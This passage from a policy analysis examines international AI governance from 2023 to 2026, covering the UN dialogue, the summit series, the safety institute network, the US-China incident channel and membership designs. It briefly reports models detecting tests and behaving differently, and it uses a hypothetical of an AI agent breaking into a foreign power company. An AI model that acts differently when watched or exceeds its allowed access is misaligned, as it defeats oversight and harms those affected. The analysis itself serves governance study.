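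Lovelace's worry about authoritarian influence, like the 2023 case against inviting China, applies much more strongly to a body that handles secrets or licenses models than to a panel that can only summarise research. American officials may fear that the panel will shape later rules or lead to a stronger body. China has already urged the panel to make help for developing countries a "core issue", which could take attention away from catastrophic risks. But the United States could resist that more easily by taking part, as democracies did at the ITU.

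### What happened in Geneva

The Dialogue is open to every UN member, along with companies, researchers and civil society. It meets for up to two days a year to discuss subjects including safe AI, the needs of developing countries, human rights, open models and ways to make national rules compatible. Its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion.

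The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. With 163 delegations, discussion was bound to be shallow. A three-minute speech from each would have taken more than eight hours in total.

The scientific panel presented a preliminary report that described a lack of reliable ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents and found that most AI governance was voluntary and took place within companies. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then reported agreement on four broad points. The first two were that AI has great promise if governments weigh its risks and build the skills to use it, and that large gaps in computing power and expertise remain between countries. The other two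 were that governments and others must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Agreement on human rights looks weaker in the countries' own statements. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, found no reference to human rights in the statements by Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention them. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it at the UN in February, so the group seems to have settled on what all its members could accept. Japan's omission shows that like-minded democracies can also differ in what they stress.

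According to EJIL: Talk!, real commitments are more likely on access to AI technology, which most developing countries care about and which fits the UN's development work. Another proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could mean shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. Chatham House said that none of this could bind the United States or China.

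The Geneva meeting therefore greatly improved input but did not require any government to change its behaviour. The next meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a slightly harder task because its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and try to agree on common priorities for international AI governance, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly may then reconsider the future of the Dialogue and the panel when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology in the session that begins in September 2027.

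### What the public thinks

Governments would have a practical reason to widen an AI body's membership if doing so made people more willing to support the body. The best recent evidence on AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a conjoint experiment in which respondents chose between two proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

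Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation, but only about three points more likely to choose one with international rules than one with national rules. People with high incomes, high education and professional jobs did not differ significantly from others on this question.

Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

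An American survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found more enthusiasm for cooperation. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. Each extra point respondents gave the importance of monitoring AI on a ten-point scale was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Worry about Chinese dominance made no significant difference to that choice.

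Neither survey isolates the effect of membership, because "international" rules could come from the whole UN or from five close allies, and a "multinational partnership" could include China or exist to compete with it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, used a conjoint experiment to study beliefs about international organisations more generally, but varied qualities such as an organisation's authority and purpose rather than its membership.

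Climate research offers closer evidence of how membership affects legitimacy. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve surveyed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They varied both the number of countries in an agreement and the share of world emissions those countries produced, so the effect of each could be measured separately. Support was higher when more countries took part. But this may be because people wanted other countries to share the cost of cutting emissions, not because they cared whether those countries had a say.

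An experiment could describe an AI coalition with the same safety rules and expected results each time, and change only the members: five democracies, the same five plus China, or every UN member. Its participants would also need to include officials, since they decide whether their countries join.

### When legitimacy changes what states do

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that fits their preferences. Their survey measured those preferences but not compliance. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons states follow rules: they fear punishment, they expect to benefit, or they accept the rule as legitimate. It is often hard to tell which reason applies, because states describe all three as respect for the rules.

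Legitimacy alone does little to make a powerful state accept a rule that threatens something it considers vital. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it, and it has not eliminated any warheads. A UN majority for a ban on superintelligence would probably have as little effect on the United States or China if either expected a decisive military advantage from building it.

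In June 2000, the Financial Action Task Force listed 15 places it considered weak on money laundering, and the OECD listed 35 it considered tax havens. Both lists included Panama and the Bahamas, which had no vote in either of these rich countries' clubs. The money-laundering campaign worked, at least on paper. Banks treated listed places with suspicion, and by 2006 every place the task force had ever listed had changed its laws enough to come off the list.

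The tax campaign went much worse. Jason Sharman, in *Havens in a Storm* (2006), argues that the small states won by persuading others that the OECD was acting unfairly. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members, had declined to support the project, so the organisation was threatening outsiders over practices it tolerated among its own members. The United States withdrew its support for much of the campaign in 2001, and the OECD retreated. Many havens agreed to share tax information about a decade later, after the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with heavy penalties. By then the OECD had also given the havens equal seats in its tax forum, so it is hard to know how much the seats contributed to their agreement.

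An AI coalition that punished outsiders for weak rules while some of its own members had none would face the same charge of hypocrisy. The charge would do the most damage if the penalties depended on the willingness of many governments and companies to apply them, because it would give each one a respectable excuse to stop.

Legitimacy probably matters most for warnings, since nobody can force a government to report a danger that only it has noticed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories, because companies in rich countries were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Indonesia's full membership of the organisation had not been enough to secure its cooperation. The members took until 2011 to agree on a system that gave countries supplying samples a better claim to the vaccines.

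## What AI bodies with narrow and broad membership have produced

By December 2026, governments had set up enough AI bodies to compare what narrow and broad groups have done. None of them has applied the similar-approach criterion strictly, so the closest comparison is between groups of mostly like-minded states and groups that include rivals.

| Body | Members or signatories | China and the US | Main outputs | Binding? | Known effect on behaviour |
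|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Declaration on frontier AI; a science report | No | Leading companies published safety policies beforehand |
| Seoul summit (2024) | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU | US only | Plan to link safety institutes; promises from 16 companies | No | Several companies published risk thresholds near the deadline |
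| Paris summit (2025) | About 60 | China only | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | None known |
| New Delhi summit (2026) | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Both | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits | No | None known |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU | US only | Three joint tests; best-practice guidance | No | Institutes compared their testing methods |
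| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Seven countries and the EU | US only | Code of conduct for developers | No | About 20 organisations filed public reports in 2025 |
| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | Open to 57 states and the EU | US signed; China cannot yet | Treaty | Yes, once in force | None yet |
| UN dialogue and panel (2025) | All 193 UN members | China supports both; US objects to both | Annual meeting; preliminary science report | No | None known |
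| WAICO (2026) | 38 founding members | China only | Founding agreement | Yes, but with no known duty to test models | None yet |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | Two countries | Both | Plans for talks and an incident channel | No | None known |

Ten bodies are too few to separate the effect of membership from other factors, and they are not independent cases. The network of institutes, for example, grew out of the Seoul summit.

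The bodies also have different jobs. A few technical teams can run the same test on a model in several languages within months, while a UN meeting has to produce text that 193 governments will accept. If the network finishes more work than the UN, the reason may be its small size or an easier task.

The United States signed the Seoul texts under President Biden but refused to sign the Paris one three weeks after President Trump took office. Differences between the two summits therefore partly reflect the change in American policy under a new president.

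Outputs are also much easier to count than dangers avoided. The table would include a declaration that changed nothing, but it could miss a private warning that stopped an attack, because the public might never hear about it. The last column includes only publicly reported effects, some of which might have happened without the body.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both the United States and China signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not require any government to act on this warning, and it accepted that countries would regulate in different ways.

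On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies on a plan for governments to help test models before and after release. China was not in this group. The summit thus produced a shallow text for everyone and a more demanding plan for like-minded governments, much as supporters of restricted membership would expect.

But the plan was voluntary, and companies were slow to follow it. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had still not given the British institute access to their models before release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release and published the results, without needing the group's other members.

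At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and agreed to connect their safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement promising to work out thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. China attended but did not sign.

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Each promised to do the following:

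1. Assess the risks of its models before and during training and before release.
2. Set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below them.
4. Not develop or release a model at all if it could not do so.
5. Publish its policy on all this before the next summit, in Paris.

One of the sixteen was Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai. A summit could therefore get a promise from a Chinese developer without the Chinese government signing.

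These commitments are the best evidence that a summit changed what developers did. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first versions before Seoul, so the summit did not prompt those. But Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all released a policy or a draft in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the commitments influenced them. None of the twelve companies was Chinese.

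It is less clear that the policies restrain anyone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, partly because it saw little benefit in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. A coalition is meant to relieve that competitive pressure, but the Seoul commitments had not done so. California has since made part of those commitments binding by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

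Chinese companies may have borrowed the idea of safety commitments from the Seoul summit. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Some of these, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, were similar to the Seoul commitments. But Chinese officials and companies had been discussing AI safety for years, so the summit may not have prompted the Chinese commitments.

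President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit of February 2025 to attract investment, and its main statement concerned access to AI, jobs, energy use and competition between companies. The statement did not contain the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, India and the EU.

The United States and the United Kingdom both favoured light regulation at home, but they refused to sign the summit statement for largely different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The British government complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security.

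The United States, the United Kingdom and China again endorsed a joint declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the projects it listed were voluntary. The United States endorsed it in the same week that its delegation "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so the declaration probably did not commit the United States to anything.

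Over the series, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the attention to catastrophic risk fell. It is hard to blame the extra members for this, because the Bletchley declaration had slightly more signatories than the Seoul ministers' statement, China among them, and described the danger more bluntly than Paris or New Delhi did. The hosts' aims seem to have mattered more. Britain called a meeting about the safety of advanced models, while France wanted investment and India wanted access for developing countries. Even five like-minded states would probably have said little about pathogens if they had met to discuss investment.

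### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best example of a narrow group doing technical work. It began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement built on the agreement leaders had signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed that agreement but did not become separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

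The members planned to work on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development, but each could decide what to share.

The network would not meet a strict "similar approach" criterion, because only some of its members have binding AI laws. The members' institutes have still tested models together, which requires agreement on how to run the tests but not on what governments should do with the results.

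The network's three joint testing exercises were mostly experiments in how to test:

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given | Small differences in how institutes set up the same test could change the scores |
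| Second, published June 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and AI graders needed human checks |
| Third, July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks | Test settings and the way testers read an agent's actions affected the results |

In the second exercise, the institutes translated prompts into languages including Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. An AI system graded the answers, and people who spoke the language then checked its grades. The human checkers and the AI system often disagreed enough to matter, so an institute that relied on automatic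 grading could have reported that a model was safer in some languages than it was.

The third exercise was harder because it tested agents, which take many steps, such as opening files, writing code and sending messages. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain's led on cyberattacks. They found that a final pass or fail could be misleading. An agent might avoid a harmful action because it recognised the danger or because it got confused before it could finish the task, and testers had to read its steps to tell which.

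This work was useful but modest, and a small group probably did it faster than a large one would have. The institutes learned to measure more consistently, but no developer is known to have delayed or changed a model because of a joint exercise. The models in the first two exercises were already public, so anyone could have tested them.

The published accounts of the second and third exercises list participants from nine of the network's ten members, but none from the American institute. All ten remained on the membership list, so the list did not show that the country with the most frontier developers was missing from much of the network's joint work.

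The word "safety" also became unpopular. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over its coordination.

The new name describes what the network had been doing. It may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, since its government was suspicious of safety rules but wanted good measurements. Measurement is a narrower aim, though, because an institute can measure how well a model attacks computer networks without saying whether its developer should release it.

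In July 2026 the network published a best-practice document, continuing the work on common testing methods it had announced in 2024. Members do not have to follow it, and its effect will depend on whether national institutes change their tests and companies accept the results. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in the same month is a more concrete achievement, but it came from two close allies that already shared secrets rather than the whole network.

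### China's counterpart

China was absent from the network's launch and had no obvious candidate to send. In February 2025, during the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign safety institutes.

The association is a coalition of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a think tank under China's industry ministry and several other bodies, some of which test models themselves. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It also advises the government. It had no clear power to demand a model from a Chinese company, though Britain's institute lacks that power too.

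Supporters of inviting a Chinese institute can point out that the network publishes most of its methods, so the institute could already read about the translated prompts and the problems with automatic grading. Chinese testers could have helped check the Mandarin answers, and they could run the same tests on Chinese models before release, which foreign testers usually cannot do. Regular technical work would also give officials on each side someone to call in an emergency.

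The objections are stronger for some of the network's newer work, such as detailed tests of an AI agent's hacking ability, which could help an intelligence service. Because the Chinese association works closely with the state, other members would have to assume that anything they gave it could reach Chinese security agencies. They might then withhold their best methods from the whole network.

Inviting the Chinese association might also drive the United States away. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and they could easily decide that a network that included China was not worth supporting. Losing access to the American institute would hurt the network more than gaining the Chinese association would help it, at least while the American institute has closer relations with the leading developers. But the Americans were already absent from two of the three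 exercises, and by autumn 2026 their government was planning to exchange testing methods with China directly.

Under the network's formal entry condition, the founders could either accept or refuse the Chinese association. The mission statement refers to safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that support safety and evaluation. Kenya joined before it had a dedicated institute, so the founders were willing to be flexible.

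### Science across the divide

Chinese and Western scientists have worked together more easily on reports than their governments have on tests. The governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, to lead a review of research on advanced AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025.

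Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full report. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and both China and the United States took part. The report set out the evidence on what models could do, what might go wrong and which safeguards existed, but did not recommend policies. It also explained the experts' disagreements. For example, some contributors thought loss of control was implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve urgent attention.

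This design makes broad membership much less of a problem, because governments do not have to agree on a law and scientists do not have to produce one opinion where the evidence supports several. But a government can praise the report and do nothing. The leaders' statement from the Paris summit, held less than two weeks after the report was published, hardly mentioned the danger of catastrophe.

The second report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organisations supported it. China was still among the supporters, but the United States declined to back it. The report found that some models could detect when they were being tested and behaved differently, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. American companies build many of these models, so the report remained relevant to the United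 States even without its government's support.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was a less official effort. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore in April, during a major machine-learning conference. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

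The consensus also explains why rivals might share some of this research. Competing aircraft manufacturers exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry, and AI developers could share methods for detecting dangerous capabilities for the same reason. The participants were less optimistic about research that would give one developer a commercial advantage. Some safety research benefits the whole industry and also gives one developer an advantage, so the two kinds are hard to separate.

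The two documents suggest that a difference in regulatory philosophy is a poor reason to keep scientists apart, but neither shows that a broad coalition could agree on rules. Bengio and the Singapore organisers asked researchers what was true or worth studying, and on those questions Chinese and American scientists may have more in common with each other than with their own governments.

### The US-China dialogue

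The United States and China have opposing approaches to AI regulation, but in September 2026 they agreed to talk regularly about AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. A similar-approach criterion would have ruled out that agreement.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but issued no joint statement and held no second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this. Neither side wanted to give up that control anyway, but the short agreement was still more than the Geneva talks had achieved.

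*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formally establish it. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless.

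Xi then visited Washington. *‘Under human control’* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted Trump's public position with the private talks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement between the two leaders.

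Both governments published their versions within about a day. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which were otherwise nearly identical. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by or in November, and establish a channel for incidents. The Associated Press also reported plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

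The agreement looked closer to the American position than to the Chinese one. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist pointed out that China had long wanted a comprehensive approach with ethical guidelines, while the United States preferred one limited to safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States too, Sputnik reported. China could apparently accept a narrow agreement with a rival without giving up its broader programme.

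Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a channel only requires the two sides to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, and that they do not have to trust each other first. Sun suggested that the two sides name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, so that each could quickly find out what had happened and whether the other had intended it.

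If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. Washington could quickly tell them that it was an accident, which computers were involved and how to block the agent. They might not believe it was an accident, but they could check the technical details. It doesn't matter for this purpose that only one of the two countries requires approval for chatbots.

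Older communication channels between the United States and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

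Another gap is private-sector involvement, which Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok was a key missing element. In the invented example, OpenAI would know about the accident before the US government did. If the company took a week to find out what its agents had done, or its lawyers advised it to stay quiet, the government would have nothing to send.

### What happened in November

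Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the dialogue there to include sharing testing methods and creating a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

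Relations had also become more difficult that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a warm mood and unresolved disputes over technology.

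The next day, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI but described it in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation.

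China's account was even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention any agreement on military decisions. Both governments had announced the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, whereas this time the specific promise came from one American official in a television interview. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

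Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Officials may have met privately, so the November exchange could have happened without an announcement. On the public evidence, though, the dialogue has produced an intention to warn each other and disputed wording about weapons.

Even so, the channel could let just two governments exchange warnings about nearly all frontier development, which neither the ten-member network nor the 38 founders of WAICO can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If each government names the office that will answer the channel, that would be an early sign that it is real.

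## Matching members to tasks

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier models with only two governments. A group that tests models in many languages needs more members, and a group that handles unpatched security flaws should probably be smaller than the network of safety institutes. A coalition could therefore give each task its own list of members. Two published plans partly do this, one by ranking members in tiers and the other by splitting the AI summits into two tracks. A coalition could also admit a state in stages, giving it more access as it proves reliable.

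### Tiers in the network of safety institutes

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three tiers of membership shortly before the network first met in November 2024.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established safety institute or equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use everything the network shares |
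| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety has only begun | Join working groups, use some shared resources, watch decisions without a vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Advise, and join particular projects |

China had no national institute at the time. Adan and colleagues suggested making China an associate, or inviting individual Chinese scientists and institutions as observers. Their candidates included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built a widely used platform for testing models, and a governance institute at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua and the laboratory have since joined China's own safety association, so inviting either separately would now look like a snub to the association.

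The associate tier would combine countries that need opposite treatment. Countries with little expertise need training and as much access as they can use, while China already has the expertise and core members would want to limit what it sees. Kenya, which joined the real network before it had a dedicated institute, would have been an associate under these rules. If China were one too, their shared status would not help core members decide how much access to give each country.

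The plan also sorts information by how sensitive it is, which seems more useful. Institutes could safely share how they were set up, which models they think need testing, what software they use and what they count as an AI incident. They might hold back details of a model's design, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities. For tests that touch on national security, Adan and colleagues would limit sharing to institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. They also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, partly because the network cannot pressure companies as the American and British governments can. The most sensitive work would therefore stay in a small group inside the core.

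### Two tracks at the AI summits

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo published before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing the summits into two tracks by subject. The first would cover the governance of the most capable systems, including risks that cross borders. The second would bring together a much wider group of countries to discuss how AI could serve the public.

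They suggested four criteria for the first track:

- national AI capability
- legal authority over the developers of the most advanced systems
- a concentration of expert talent
- an "established or developing" regulatory framework

On that basis, they thought the first track might include Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Leading AI companies could attend as observers.

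The fourth criterion is whether a state has AI rules or is writing some, regardless of whether they resemble other states' rules, so China and the United States can both be on the list. But the memo gives no thresholds or weights, and a state might not have to meet all four criteria, so nobody could work out the list from them. Brazil is missing even though it was debating an AI law, while Spain is included. The EU and five of its members would hold six of the sixteen places, and Africa and Latin America would have none. Kenya is the only member of the safety institutes' network that is not on the list.

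Velasco and colleagues accepted that opening the summits to every country would bring the most legitimacy, but expected slow decisions, weaker outcomes and an agenda that kept growing. It would also duplicate what the UN already does. Letting each host choose the guests, as happened at Bletchley, is quick and lets the host tailor the meeting to its aims, but they objected that attendance could change from year to year and that hosts might favour their friends. Later summits partly support this worry, since the subject moved from safety to investment and access as the hosts changed. The proposed solution would only partly fix this, because hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produced, and a host with little interest in catastrophic risk could still leave it out of the final text.

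The memo does not settle who would apply the criteria the first time. This matters a lot because the countries that drew up the initial list of first-track members would decide who could change it. Only first-track members could bid to host a summit, and they would also choose between the bids, set the first track's agenda and help decide who attended the second.

The International Atomic Energy Agency divides this power. Its outgoing board designates 13 of the 35 members of the next board, mostly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the other 22. An AI summit could copy this by letting the other countries elect some first-track members.

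Without elected seats, a state just outside the list, such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia, might try to qualify by building data centres or passing a law. Most countries could not qualify this way. They would probably attend the second track for any training and money it offered, and take their complaints about the first to the UN or WAICO. They would have reason to complain, because their ministers would discuss the benefits of AI while the first track's sixteen members decided how much danger to accept on everyone's behalf.

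### Admission by conduct

Under staged admission, a state's access would depend on its record in the coalition. The argument for starting with a few committed states instead concerns the order in which states join and what they want when they do. Adan and colleagues come closest to staged admission by proposing fixed-term projects that include outsiders such as Chinese research institutions. If a project went badly, the problems would end when the project did, and members would know more when choosing partners for the next one.

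A fuller version might have four stages:

1. The candidate adopts the coalition's definition of an incident and names an office that will answer warnings.
2. It joins a short project, such as testing a public model in its own language.
3. It reports incidents at home and lets members compare its tests of its own developers' models with theirs.
4. Members share results with it that could do harm if they leaked.

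Good behaviour at an easy stage is weak evidence of how a candidate will behave at a harder one. Suppose members think a candidate is equally likely to be honest or to be planning to cheat later. An honest state gets through a project without a breach 95 percent of the time, and one planning to cheat does so 90 percent of the time, because the project contains nothing worth stealing. After three clean projects, the chance that the candidate is honest rises only from 50 to 54 percent. If each project contained something so tempting that a state planning to cheat would get through without a breach only half the time, three clean projects would raise the chance to 87 percent.

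The early stages therefore have to include a tempting chance to cheat that would do the coalition only tolerable harm. For example, members could give each candidate a slightly different set of test questions and check whether those questions turn up in a developer's training data. This would still catch only careless leaks, because an intelligence service that copied the questions and kept quiet would pass.

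Members could also move back a stage if their policies changed. A government that stopped reporting incidents could drop from the third stage to the second without the coalition having to expel it.

### Research that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of rivals doing safety research together. The research might make AI more capable in general, or it might help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also give the partner a chance to do deliberate harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

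They then assessed four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Better |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Better |
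| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with them | Worse |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can hack into networks | Methods for testing a model's limits also help to improve it, and the work may reveal national secrets | Worse |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it usually means confirming a claim that both sides already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew beforehand how much the other would see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, which would make backdoors harder to hide. Still, research on how to inspect a data centre is much easier to share than the inspection itself.

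Protocols are safer because they mostly record what all the partners already know. Some cooperation in the less suitable areas would also be safe. Sharing general software for running tests would reveal little, as would jointly studying whether models produce false or biased answers. The plan for the United States and China to exchange testing methods could therefore be fairly harmless or quite risky, depending on the methods.

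These are the researchers' judgements, and they did not measure how often such cooperation goes wrong or estimate its benefits. Even so, American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 American work on AI safety has had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country.

None of the four risks depends much on how a partner regulates AI, and a country with a very different law could still help define an incident.

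### Seven tasks and their members

The table below applies the same reasoning to a coalition's wider work. Cells marked E rest on evidence about AI, those marked P on precedent from another field, and those marked A on argument.

| Task | States it needs | What to keep secret | Cost of a missing member | Entry test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review published science | As many as have researchers to offer (A) | Nothing (E) | Small: the second International AI Safety Report appeared without American support (E) | Open membership (A) |
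| Agree on test methods | States with testing teams and speakers of many languages (E) | Test questions and ways to draw out dangerous abilities (A) | Moderate: testers miss failures in languages they do not speak (A) | Capability, meaning expertise (A) |
| Share unfixed weaknesses | Two or three states with access to developers (E) | Almost everything, until the developer fixes the flaw (A) | Small for finding the flaw, larger for a country exposed to it (A) | A record of keeping secrets (P) |
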